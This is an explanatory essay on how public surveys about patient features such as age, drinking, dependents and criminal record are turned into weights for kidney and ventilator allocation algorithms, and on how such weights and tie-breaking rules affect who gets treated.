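# Should AI systems follow public judgments about features that people say should not matter?

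## Scarce treatments and two ways to ask the public who should get them

Doctors sometimes have one donated kidney and two patients who could use it. Suppose one patient is 30 and the other is 70, each had about one alcoholic drink a month before the diagnosis, and neither has any other major health problem. Doctors can estimate how each would fare with the kidney, but they cannot test whether the younger patient has the better claim to it.

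Choices like this are common. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021, *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*), and the shortage of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic raised the same question. For about a decade, researchers have described such patients to members of the public, asked who should get the treatment, and turned the answers into numbers that a computer can use to rank patients. Some of those numbers give weight to age, drinking, having children to support or a criminal record, which many people, professional bodies or laws reject as grounds for deciding who gets treated. Anyone who builds an AI system from the public's answers has to decide how it should handle these features.

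Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people about such patients in two ways. The direct way was to ask which features should count. A *feature* is a fact about a person that a decision rule could use, such as age, drinking or number of dependents, and a person's answer about whether it should count is a *stated judgment*. The researchers asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. People named age 80 times as a feature that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not, though the question had offered age as an example, which probably led more people to name it.

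The indirect way is to describe two patients and ask who should get the kidney, so nobody has to state a view about age. A new group of 289 people chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70, light or heavy drinkers, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Many such choices together show how much of one feature outweighs another, which is called an *elicited tradeoff*. The researchers' model of these choices predicts that about 60% of people would pick a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day over a 70-year-old who hardly drank, which means that heavy drinking offsets most of the advantage of being 40 years younger.

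When both patients hardly drank, the younger one's predicted share is about 93%. The model scores the 30-year-old at 1.00 and the 70-year-old at 0.070, and the share is 1.00 divided by the sum of the two scores. These patients differ only in age, so the gap between their scores comes from the *weight* of age. A weight is a number for how strongly a feature affects a model's choice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg advise against asking people for the weights directly, because people seem to be better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should matter when they conflict.

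A general rule such as "age alone should not count" is a *stated principle* when the public, a profession or a law endorses it. A feature is a *proxy* for another when it carries information about it, as age and life expectancy do about each other. The survey gave no life expectancy for either patient, but anyone who reads that a patient is 70 can make a guess. So the 93% figure doesn't show whether people favour youth as such or the patient who will probably get more years out of the kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether age is only a proxy for life expectancy, and suggest experiments that vary the two separately.

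### Why anyone would build such a system

Software already allocates kidneys. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another, and there are too many possible combinations for a person to search. Committees set the priorities that go into the software, and Freedman and colleagues describe the results as often opaque and ad hoc. On this view, the software contains moral weights whether or not anyone surveys the public, and a survey at least makes their origin traceable.

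Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a 3 a.m. phone call that a transplant surgeon told them about. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon, half asleep and without patient charts, had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. They want a program that predicts what the surgeon would decide when rested, informed and unbiased. The surgeon would still make the decision, but a disagreement with the program would be a reason to stop and think, or to call a colleague. They also argue that because the public pays for public hospitals, it has some right to see its values represented there.

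For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight. Four changed their opinions during the interview, which is a problem for any method that treats a person's choices as evidence of fixed preferences.

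The weights also matter for a newer reason. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that hospitals are bringing general-purpose language models into clinical work. If someone asks such a model to choose between two patients, it will usually give an answer, even though nobody may have chosen how much weight it gives each feature of the patients.

None of the academic kidney studies sets actual allocation policy. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange. Patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers would need to help set the weights for that. Dickerson and colleagues use simplified kidney dilemmas to test how language models handle moral tradeoffs, and say they are not evaluating clinical allocation policies.

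Officials have nonetheless tried something similar. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the allocation rules in the United States, ran an exercise that turned comparisons between pairs of patients into weights for a possible points system. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports 431 participants, of whom 65% worked in transplant hospitals and 1% came from the general public or fell under "other", and warns that this was "not a public opinion survey". The features compared were also less contentious than those in the academic surveys. They included medical urgency, waiting time and expected survival after the transplant, but not drinking, criminal record or dependents, and age was explicitly included only as priority for patients under 18. The project was still under way three years later,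 when *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), from the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), gave a progress update and proposed no policy change at that time.

### What "should not matter" can mean

People who write about features that "should not matter" can have different situations in mind, and an argument that works in one situation may fail in another.

Sometimes most respondents reject using a feature, and race is the clearest case. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 525 people in the United Kingdom which facts about a patient it would be wrong to consider when ventilators run short. Race was the most common answer, volunteered by 56%, followed by gender at 45%. A designer can therefore leave race out of a system without overruling the public. Freedman and colleagues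 left race out of the patient descriptions in their survey, so nobody could choose by it.

Sometimes the same person rejects a feature in principle but uses it in choices. For example, a respondent might say that age should not count and then give the kidney to the 30-year-old every time. The question is then which answer is better evidence of what that person values. To establish that such people exist, a researcher has to put both questions to the same respondents. The surveys by Freedman and colleagues cannot establish this because different people answered each one. The 93% also does not contradict the answers of the first group, who mostly said that age should count. In Chan and colleagues' second survey, 43% of people said that being disabled should count neither for nor against a patient, but the researchers suspect that some of them might still pass over a disabled patient if they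 had to choose between two patients.

Sometimes the public accepts a feature that professional guidance or the law rejects. In the same British study, 81% of the first group named age as something that *should* be considered, whereas the British Medical Association's guidance of April 2020 said that decisions to give or withhold treatment should not be based on age. The public and the profession probably disagree less than this suggests. When respondents explained why age mattered, 64% of the explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery. Many people may therefore have been using age as a proxy for things that the guidance allows doctors to weigh, including the prospect of recovery. Chan and colleagues also asked a separate group of 505 people whether being older should count for a patient, against, or neither, and only 21% said against.

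So an AI system that follows what people say should matter, even when their choices differ, would exclude race but, going by the open-ended answers in either country, include age. People who cite "age should not count" against the public's choices are usually citing a profession, a law or a minority of respondents, and they need a reason why that view should prevail.

### Three policies for the same two patients

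A designer can have the system follow people's choices, whatever they say about age in the abstract. The system then applies the weights that best fit those choices, which favor giving the kidney to the 30-year-old. The designer must also decide whether the system always picks the patient with the higher score or picks at random in proportion to the scores, and either could be described as following the public. The fitted model predicts that about 7 people in 100 would have chosen the 70-year-old. Under the first rule the 70-year-old would never get the kidney, and under the second he or she would get it about one time in fifteen.

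If the system instead defers to the principle, it does not count age alone as a reason to prefer either patient, even if it knows both ages. This rule overrides the survey choices. Nothing else separates the two patients, so each should get an equal chance, and the designer has to build in the random choice. Freedman and colleagues note that standard exchange software treats all patient profiles alike, but that details of the program determine which of two equally good solutions it picks. Such software avoids favoring the young without ensuring that each patient has an equal chance.

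Excluding the feature means that the designer keeps age out of the system's data, on the ground that there is a moral or legal reason to bar it whatever people choose. Without age, the two patients look identical, since each has one drink a month and no other major health problem. If the system has only that information, the result is a tie, just as under deference, but real medical files contain more.

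US policy already uses expected survival to help allocate some kidneys. HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives a formula based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. Lower scores mean longer expected survival. For a patient without diabetes, each year of age above 25 adds 0.047 points, so the 70-year-old has 1.88 points more than the 30-year-old on age alone. If neither has diabetes, an earlier transplant or any time on dialysis, the younger patient's raw score is 0.365 and the older patient's is 2.245. The network converts raw scores into percentages by comparing them with everyone on the waiting list. Candidates at 20% or below get priority for the fifth of kidneys with the best expected quality, and the network does not use the score for the rest. In the guide's examples, a raw score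 of 0.967 converts to 9% and one of 1.869 to 32%, so the younger patient would get priority and the older one would not.

If an AI system sees this score but neither birth date, and gives any weight to survival, it will favour the 30-year-old, much as it would have done by following the choices. A system that deferred to the principle would still toss the coin, provided its designer noticed that the whole difference in score came from age. Whether the system with the hidden birth dates has done anything wrong depends on why someone objects to using age. Someone who objects to valuing an old person's life less than a young person's may accept expected survival as a medical reason, but someone who objects that older patients keep losing out will have the same objection to this system.

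## What people say should and should not count

The simplest way for a designer to find out which features people think should and should not count is to ask them an open-ended question. When Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney allocation, people mentioned age most often, by a wide margin. Health behaviour, meaning things that people can mostly control, such as diet and drug use, came next, with 53 mentions as something that should count and 5 as something that should not. General health had 44 and 9, dependents 18 and 5, a criminal record 9 and 4, the patient's expected future 8 and 1, and contribution to society 7 and 3.

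The researchers kept a category if more people wanted it in than out. All of these categories pass, even criminal record, which at least 87 of the 100 people never mentioned. But support dropped sharply after the third category, general health, so only the top three were used in the survey in which people chose between patients. The descriptions of the imaginary patients therefore left out children, even though dependents had more than three supporters for every objector.

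The researchers used age as their example because it came up often in informal trials and kidney policy already took some account of it. They hoped the example would have little effect on the answers, but they report no comparison with a form that left it out, so nobody knows how much of age's lead came from the example.

Chan and colleagues also used age as an example, but told their 525 British respondents that some people might want it considered and others might not. Each person could name five features that a doctor should consider when ventilators run short and five that it would be wrong to consider. A few months later, 505 other people rated 30 features from +3 (should count strongly in the patient's favour) to −3 (should count strongly against), with 0 for a feature that should not count at all. The table compares some of the answers with those from the kidney survey.

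| Feature | Kidneys, open question: mentions for / against using it | Ventilators, open question: % for / against using it | Ventilators, rating: average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 / 10 | 81 / 19 | being older: +0.47 |
| Dependents | 18 / 5 | 36 / 7 | +1.06 |
| Criminal record | 9 / 4 | 5 / 5 | violent: −0.65; non-violent: −0.03 |
| Contribution to society | 7 / 3 | 12 / under 1 | past: +0.46; future: +0.58 |
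| Pregnancy | no figure | 3 / under 1 | +1.98 |
| Citizenship | no figure | 4 / 10 | being a UK citizen: +0.83 |
| Gender | no figure | 8 / 45 | being female: +0.28 |
| Race | no figure | 4 / 56 | minority race: +0.40 |

After race and gender, people most often said it was wrong to consider economic status (41%), followed by religion and social status (24% each). The 81% and 19% for age come from separate questions, and the same person could name age in answer to both, so they add up to 100% only by coincidence.

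The 81% is the share of people who thought age should affect the decision, in either direction. An assistant sorted the written answers into categories and put "age should matter" in the same category as "younger people should get priority". A request to protect the elderly would have gone there as well, so the figure doesn't show that four in five people would put the young first.

### Features that nobody thinks of

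When people rated features from a list, the strongest points in a patient's favour were that he or she would die very soon without a ventilator (+2.02), was pregnant (+1.98), had waited a long time (+1.66) or was in extreme discomfort (+1.62). The strongest points against were a violent crime in the past (−0.65), having caught COVID-19 through needless risky activities (−0.41) and being responsible for the infection (−0.33).

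Only 3% of the first group wrote down pregnancy, yet 86% of the second group wanted it to count in the patient's favour. The first group presumably overlooked pregnancy rather than rejected it, perhaps because they pictured a typical COVID patient as someone older.

More people also wanted crime to count against patients when asked about it directly. Freedman and colleagues had guessed that as many as 30 of their 100 respondents might have said a criminal record should count if asked directly. In Britain, 5% volunteered criminal history as relevant, but when Chan and colleagues asked the second group about it, 46% wanted a violent crime to count against a patient and 21% wanted a non-violent crime to count.

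If a designer applied the kidney study's rule to the first British survey, keeping a feature only if more people want it in than out, criminal history would be dropped, because 24 people named it as relevant and 28 as irrelevant. Citizenship would be dropped too. In the second group, 41% thought that being a UK citizen should count in a patient's favour, and 55% said that it should not count. Either feature may still be a bad one to use, but a handful of people decided both results. Nearly everyone else left the features unmentioned on a blank form, which is poor evidence that the public wants them left out. The evidence on race is much better, because more than half of the first group volunteered it as wrong to consider and over 75% of the second group gave it a zero.

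Ratings have their own weakness, because people seem reluctant to mark a sick person down. Of the 30 features, 25 have a positive average, including being obese and being a politician. So the +0.47 for being older is hard to take at face value. It is about the same as the score for belonging to a minority race, which most people said should not count at all. Still, more than half of respondents gave age some weight, more often in the older patient's favour than against. Some may have seen older people as more vulnerable. Chan and colleagues also point out that they ran this survey between two waves of the pandemic, when fear of overwhelmed hospitals had eased.

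### The people a majority leaves out

An average can hide disagreement. Being a celebrity scored +0.10 and having a low expected quality of life scored +0.03, so a system that used the averages as weights would almost ignore both. Most people wanted celebrity to be ignored, with over 75% choosing zero. But 59% wanted quality of life to count, and their answers cancelled out because they disagreed about the direction.

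Lists of popular features also hide disagreement. Dependents are listed as relevant in the second British survey because 57% of respondents rated them in the patient's favour, but 41% said that they should not count. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney transplants and heard reasons for both positions. Twelve thought dependents relevant, mostly because a transplant would then help more people or keep children out of foster care. Others said that this was unfair to people without children, or that it had nothing to do with medicine. One person appears in both groups. Even the supporters disagreed about the rule. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, while others would count young dependents but not adults. A system that counts dependents could therefore follow any of several rules, and each would disappoint some of the people who wanted dependents to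 count.

Ten people in the first British survey refused to name any relevant feature, and five of them explained that choosing one was unfair or discriminatory. Chan and colleagues suspect that more would have refused if the form had invited people to consider whether anything about a patient should matter. Instead, it had five blank lines for relevant features, which suggests that something should. The effect of question design is clearer in *Exploring Public Perspectives on Organ Donation in Makkah, Saudi Arabia*. Of 1,184 people, 48.9% said that it was not important whether the recipient of an organ smoked, while 45.3% preferred a non-smoker. For age, the results include no "not important" answer, and every respondent picked one of three groups (under 18, under 40 or under 60). Anyone who objected to choosing by age was therefore recorded as preferring an age group.

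### Why people say that age should count

When people told Chan and colleagues why they had named age, most of their reasons were medical. Only 7% were openly non-medical, such as a patient's past contribution to society, and the rest fit neither description. If age is mostly a proxy for recovery or remaining years, a system that had direct information about those might satisfy people without using anyone's age.

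The kidney survey supports the same conclusion. People mentioned age 80 times and the patient's expected future, a category that included life expectancy, eight times. It is unlikely that ten times as many people cared about age itself as about the years a patient had left. More likely, "age" was the word that came to mind, partly because it was already on the page. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, eight of the 20 people used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Five people, including one of those eight, worried about discrimination against older patients. As a compromise, two of the five suggested counting age against a patient only if he or she was much older than the others.

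But age can stand for more than health. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients* (Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog, 2026), 25 people in the Netherlands thought aloud while they chose who should have surgery first. They took a high age as a sign of fewer years to live, a lower chance of success and a greater risk of complications, but also of how much someone still contributed to society. Several drew a line at retirement. Reasoning this way uses age as a proxy for social worth, which few people offer as a reason for treatment when researchers ask for one.

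*Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people favour younger patients even when prognosis is the same, which they should not do if age is only a proxy for prognosis. It asked 763 British adults to give one ventilator to either of two patients or toss a coin, an *equal-treatment option* that favours neither. In four pairs, the patients differed in age but were described as having the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. In three of these pairs, such as a 55-year-old and an 82-year-old, between 71% and 79% of respondents chose the younger patient. In the fourth, the patients were 71 and 72, and 65% tossed the coin. When the older patient was described as less likely to survive, the share choosing the younger one rose further.

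For many people, age seems to matter both as a sign of prognosis and in its own right. The 71–79% probably overstates how many think it matters in its own right, because an 82-year-old with the life expectancy of a 55-year-old is hard to imagine, and respondents may not have tried to imagine one. Some of the Dutch interviewees deliberately ignored the statement that surgery for breast cancer would not change how long the patients lived, because they didn't believe it. Respondents to the British survey also did not always favour the younger patient. When offered a frailer patient of 66 and a less frail one of 82, 44% chose the older patient and 31% the younger.

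A Canadian study gives better evidence that some people care about age for its own sake. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports on 47 members of the public who discussed how to break ties between patients with similar chances of survival. They had a day of training and deliberated a week later. Their favourite tiebreaker was the "life cycle", which gives priority to people who still have stages of life to live through, and many defended it as fairness between generations. Some still gave a medical reason, that the young cope better with intensive care. The group was divided over "absolute age" as a tiebreaker, although using it would often select the same patient as the life cycle.

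Other publics have been less willing. Calderon Ramirez and colleagues mention an online deliberation in England whose participants rejected such arguments because some people flourish late in life, for instance after retiring. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a German survey that found little support for using age as a criterion in healthcare. In the Australian paper *A qualitative study to understand public views*, ten participants said everyone should have equal access to the national health scheme regardless of age, and two wanted priority for children. That question was about a whole health service, where equal access doesn't require anyone to go without, whereas a single ventilator can save only one of two patients.

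### Drinking, risk-taking and crime

"Drinking should count" is just as ambiguous. Keswani and colleagues distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking reasons for this view. Some people treat heavy drinking as a warning that the patient may damage the new kidney, while others think that someone who knew the risks and drank anyway has a weaker claim. The first group would have little reason to pass over a patient who has been sober for ten years, but the second group might still do so. Other interviewees wanted to disregard such choices because they were in the past, or to ask whether the patient had gone through treatment for addiction.

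In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked 172 British adults whether patients' past and predicted behaviour should affect their priority for a liver transplant. Most wanted to prioritise patients who were likely to take their medication (78.6%) or to drink less after the transplant (76.5%). Far fewer wanted to prioritise those with a low risk of future crime (24.7%) or a large expected contribution to society (21.2%). People seem to accept predictions about behaviour when the behaviour affects the liver. A majority also wanted lower *past* drinking to count, which may be because they blame people for drinking or because past drinking helps predict future behaviour.

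The researchers then ran a small experiment. They told all respondents that an AI system with 90% accuracy had predicted that one patient was twice as likely as another to lose the new liver within six months. One group read that this patient's immune system was primed to attack the organ, and 91.9% agreed that the other patient should go first. The other group read that the patient was less likely to take the necessary medication, and 69.8% agreed. The risk and the accuracy were the same in both groups, so about a fifth of people appear to care why a transplant would fail and not just whether it would. The researchers allow that respondents may instead not have believed anyone could predict behaviour so well.

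*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier article on the same survey, compared respondents who were told that a committee of people would decide with respondents who were told that an AI system would. The two groups differed very little in which features they wanted used. If that holds more widely, designers of AI systems can draw on surveys that did not mention AI.

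The surveys disagree about crime. Most respondents to the liver survey called past crime irrelevant, whereas 46% of respondents to the ventilator survey would have held a violent crime against a patient, and only a minority gave it a zero. The ventilator survey asked about violent crime and the liver survey about crime in general, which may explain much of the gap. Six of the 20 kidney interviewees thought a criminal record was relevant, mainly for serious violence. Those who objected said that a criminal record had no medical bearing, that using someone's past was unfair, or that doing so would carry society's existing biases into kidney allocation.

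### How far the public agrees with doctors' guidance

The British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors in the UK, is less opposed to using age than Chan and colleagues' summary of its guidance suggests. In its *COVID-19* guidance note, the BMA tells doctors that their decisions "must not be solely based on age", but it includes age, where clinically relevant, among the factors that predict survival. In its *Statement/briefing about the use of age and/or disability in our guidance* (2020), the BMA explained that age and disability are not relevant in themselves but become relevant if their consequences make a patient significantly less likely to survive treatment. A cut-off that excluded everyone above a certain age would be illegal.

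So the people who actually disagree with the BMA about age are those who would choose the younger of two patients with equal prospects. The BMA expects doctors to use some form of "first come, first served" in that situation. Much of the public might accept this too, since 84% of those who rated the features thought a long wait should count in a patient's favour.

The public and the BMA differ more clearly over dependents. When Wilkinson and colleagues described two similar patients, one with three young children and the other with no dependents, 80% of respondents chose the parent and 18% chose to toss a coin. The BMA doesn't mention dependents, but it says that in a severe crisis doctors may have to give some priority to people who keep essential services running, such as healthcare, transport, water and electricity. It says the government should decide who these people are. Chan and colleagues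 suggest that one could argue for adding people who care for children or elderly relatives. That would bring the guidance closer to public opinion, though they say the argument's strength depends on how much the public's views ought to influence policy.

The public is more selective about essential workers than the BMA is. About two-thirds of the people who rated the features wanted to favour a health worker who had caught COVID-19 from patients, but fewer than half would favour one who did not work with COVID patients. Many people would also count violent crime or needless risk-taking against a patient, though the BMA's grounds for priority include neither.

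The BMA bases its approach on chances of survival. Under its guidance, doctors would not consider patients for intensive treatment if their probability of dying exceeded a threshold. Surprisingly, only 51% of respondents said a low chance of survival should count against a patient, and 28% said it should count in the patient's favour, perhaps because they felt the worst-off person deserved help. Support for using survival chances was stronger when Wilkinson and colleagues asked people to choose between two patients. In three of the four pairs, between 72% and 93% gave the ventilator to the patient more likely to live.

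## How choices between patients become weights in an algorithm

Freedman and colleagues described eight imaginary patients, who form 28 possible pairs. All 289 respondents judged every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices. Dickerson and colleagues later asked language models to judge the same 28 pairs.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), a thesis on the same survey, gives the wording and the raw votes. Respondents read that both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. They then had to pick one of the two (a *forced choice*). The younger patients were 30 rather than 20 so that the heavy drinkers among them would not be breaking the law. The descriptions mentioned only drinking before the diagnosis, because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the list.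 Half of the respondents saw the patients in each pair in the opposite order, which made very little difference.

People took an average of seven minutes to finish the survey, or at most 15 seconds per choice. Their average age was 37 and nobody was over 70, so few of them can have been close in age to the older patients.

The table shows how often each patient won, and two sets of scores that the researchers calculated from the votes.

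| Patient | Comparisons won | Score fitted separately for each patient | Score built from the features, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 |
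| 70, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

### From votes to scores

To get from votes to scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each patient i has a score p_i, and the predicted share of people who choose patient i over patient j is

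P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

For example, the 30-year-old light drinker with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, and the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.103. The model predicts that 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70% of people, will choose the light drinker. In the survey, 201 of the 289 respondents did, which is also about 70%. The predictions depend only on the ratios between scores, so doubling every score would not change them. The researchers therefore set the top score to 1.

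That leaves seven scores to account for the votes on 28 pairs, so some predictions are bound to be off. The model does well on the two healthy light drinkers who differ only in age. It predicts that 93% of people will choose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, and 92% did (267 votes to 22). It does badly when the same 70-year-old is paired with a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has skin cancer in remission. It predicts that 34% will choose the younger patient, but 52% did (151 votes to 138), so the scores rank the older patient higher even though the younger one got more votes. A lead of 13 votes is too small to show which patient most people would prefer, but the prediction is still 18 percentage points too low.

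A likely reason is that the model treats all 289 people as if they shared one set of scores and differed only by chance. Suppose about half of them looked at age first and considered the other features only when both patients were the same age. Those people would choose the 30-year-old in this pair however much that patient drank. A single set of scores poorly describes a group that includes both these people and others who weigh all three features together. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that moral judgments may not fit the assumptions of some methods of learning from paired choices, which are that the model has the right form, preferences are stable and there is little noise.

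### What the weight of a feature measures

The raw votes also show that people can agree more about one feature and still give more weight to another. When two healthy 30-year-olds differed only in their drinking, 278 people chose the light drinker and 11 the heavy drinker. The vote on age was less one-sided, at 267 to 22. But when the choice was between a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily and a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank, 180 people chose the 30-year-old and 109 the 70-year-old.

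A near-unanimous vote on one feature means that nearly everyone will use it when the patients are otherwise alike, but the feature may still carry little weight. Someone who cares a great deal about age and only slightly about drinking will still choose the lighter drinker of two otherwise similar 30-year-olds every time. Only pairs in which features conflict show how much of one outweighs another.

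The researchers also fitted a version of the model that has an explicit weight for each feature. They describe a patient's score as a weighted sum of features. More exactly, according to *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the software that they used, the sum gives the logarithm of the score:

log p = (weight of age × old) + (weight of drinking × heavy) + (weight of cancer × cancer) + error

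Here "old", "heavy" and "cancer" are each 1 if the description applies to the patient and 0 otherwise. The error term covers whatever the features leave out. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, each feature that applies multiplies the score by a fixed factor, whatever else is true of the patient.

The last column of the table gives the published results, which rank two of the 30-year-olds the other way round. The healthy heavy drinker scores 0.291, and the light drinker with skin cancer in remission scores 0.132. Taken at face value, these scores imply that people mind a past cancer more than heavy drinking and that 69% would choose the heavy drinker, but 70% actually chose the light drinker.

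This is almost certainly a labelling mistake and not a real disagreement between two models. Since the factors multiply, a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has skin cancer in remission should score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038. The published table gives that patient 0.089, and gives 0.038 to the healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. Swapping the second and third scores in the column, the fourth and fifth, and the sixth and seventh makes all the products correct and the order consistent with the separately fitted scores. Being 70 then multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and skin cancer in remission by 0.291. As weights in the formula, these are about −2.42, −2.03 and −1.23, so age counts most and cancer least.

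The mistake does not affect the researchers' simulations, which used the separately fitted scores. But a hospital that copied the published column into its software would favour heavy drinkers over people with cancer in remission, against the wishes of about 70% of respondents. Nothing in the software would reveal the error, which can be caught only by comparing the model's predictions with people's choices.

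Even the corrected weights are narrower than their names suggest. The "weight of age" is the effect of being 70 rather than 30, and the survey gives no information about 50-year-olds. The "weight of general health" is the effect of having skin cancer in remission, and respondents weren't told the prognosis. Freedman and colleagues say a real system would need more than two values for a feature such as age, and that people who set the priorities should be able to ask experts what a diagnosis implies.

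### How the scores break ties

Freedman and colleagues put the scores into software for kidney exchanges. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The type A patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not both, because each donor gives only one kidney. Either way, two patients get a transplant and one type B patient goes without. The modified software chooses the type B patient with the higher score.

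The program first ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. It then considers only sets of swaps that help that many patients and picks the set whose recipients have the highest total score. If a three-way swap and a two-way swap need the same donor and no other swaps are possible, the program picks the three-way swap, regardless of the patients' scores.

The researchers used the scores only to break ties because their survey had only compared one patient with one other, so its results don't show whether people would rather save two 30-year-olds or three 70-year-olds. If the program simply added up scores, a healthy 30-year-old light drinker, at 1.00, would count for more than fourteen otherwise identical 70-year-olds, at 0.070 each, which is a judgment nobody in the survey made. The gap between the scores reflects how many people would choose the younger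 of two patients, not how much more a life is worth.

### Who gains and who loses

To measure the tie-breaker's effect, the researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each version of the software. Every day some pairs of patients and donors arrived and others left. Each proposed match had a 50% chance of leading to a transplant, because many real matches fall through. Both versions matched about 62% of pairs overall. The totals could have differed, because who gets a kidney today affects who is left to match tomorrow.

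The standard software matched about 62% of patients of every kind. The modified software matched healthy 30-year-old light drinkers nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with skin cancer in remission, so even a rule that only breaks ties can have a large effect on who gets treated.

How much a patient's score mattered depended on the blood types of the patient and the donor. The hardest pairs to match have a patient with type O, who needs a kidney from a type O donor, or a donor with type AB, whose kidney suits only type AB patients. Among these pairs, a high score raised a patient's chances substantially and a low score reduced them. For everyone else the two versions gave similar results, because there were usually enough possible swaps. The public's preference for the young would therefore do little harm to a 70-year-old who is easy to match, but much more to one with type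 O blood, who already has fewer chances of a transplant.

The researchers also doubted whether the sizes of the scores meant much, since the top patient's score is more than four times the next one. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 for the top patient down to 0.993 for the bottom one, and the simulation results hardly changed. When two patients compete for one kidney, the one with the higher score gets it, however small the gap. The sizes can matter when more patients are involved. For example, the program picks the top and bottom patients over the second and third with the original scores, but does the opposite with the evenly spaced numbers. Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulations.

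The software would therefore work much the same with fairly inaccurate scores, as long as they were in the right order. It also ignores how divided people were. When respondents chose between a younger patient who drank more and a 70-year-old who drank less, 38% chose the 70-year-old. If those two patients compete for one place, the 70-year-old loses every time, just as if the vote had been unanimous.

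### Other ways to break a tie

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tried to preserve some of that disagreement by using the same survey answers to estimate how the weights of age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person. Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from this distribution, regardless of the donor's own opinions, and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Most draws, but not all, favour younger patients.

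In simulations this method also matched about 62% of pairs. The differences between kinds of patient were smaller than with a single set of scores, but they remained. Freedman also measured where each recipient ranked among the eight kinds of patient, from 1 (best) to 8, according to the weights drawn for that donor. The median was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 when the program treated everyone alike. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because it tests the program against the same randomly drawn weights that the program was trying to satisfy.

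A designer could also break ties without using any personal features. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, object to leaving the choice among tied solutions to the "whims of solvers". They propose a lottery over the best solutions, with the odds set to make patients' chances as fair as possible. One option is to maximize the lowest chance any patient has. In their simulations of an exchange over time, fairer lotteries could shorten waiting times, and simply shuffling the pairs before each run worked about as well.

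When the software allows three-way swaps, a patient may appear in none of the solutions that match the most patients, so a lottery among those solutions cannot help that patient. Chang and colleagues prove that the software can include any patient who belongs to a possible two-way or three-way swap by matching at most three fewer patients in that round. Treating patients equally in a tie therefore does not reduce the number of transplants, but giving everyone some chance may reduce it.

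In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, treating all patients alike led to about as many matches as following the survey, so a designer who refuses to use age as a tie-breaker need not accept fewer transplants. But the simulations did not count years of life. Someone who wants each kidney to last as long as possible, or to add the most years of life, could still object to ignoring age.

### Every feature that gets in gets a weight

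Once a feature is in the survey, the method has no step for deciding whether it should count. The model estimates a weight for each feature, and the estimate will almost never be exactly zero. Because the order of the scores matters far more than their size, even a tiny weight can decide who gets a kidney. Suppose the survey had included dependents, and a parent scored 0.071 while an otherwise identical patient without children scored 0.070. Those scores predict that people would split almost evenly between them, yet the parent would win every tie.

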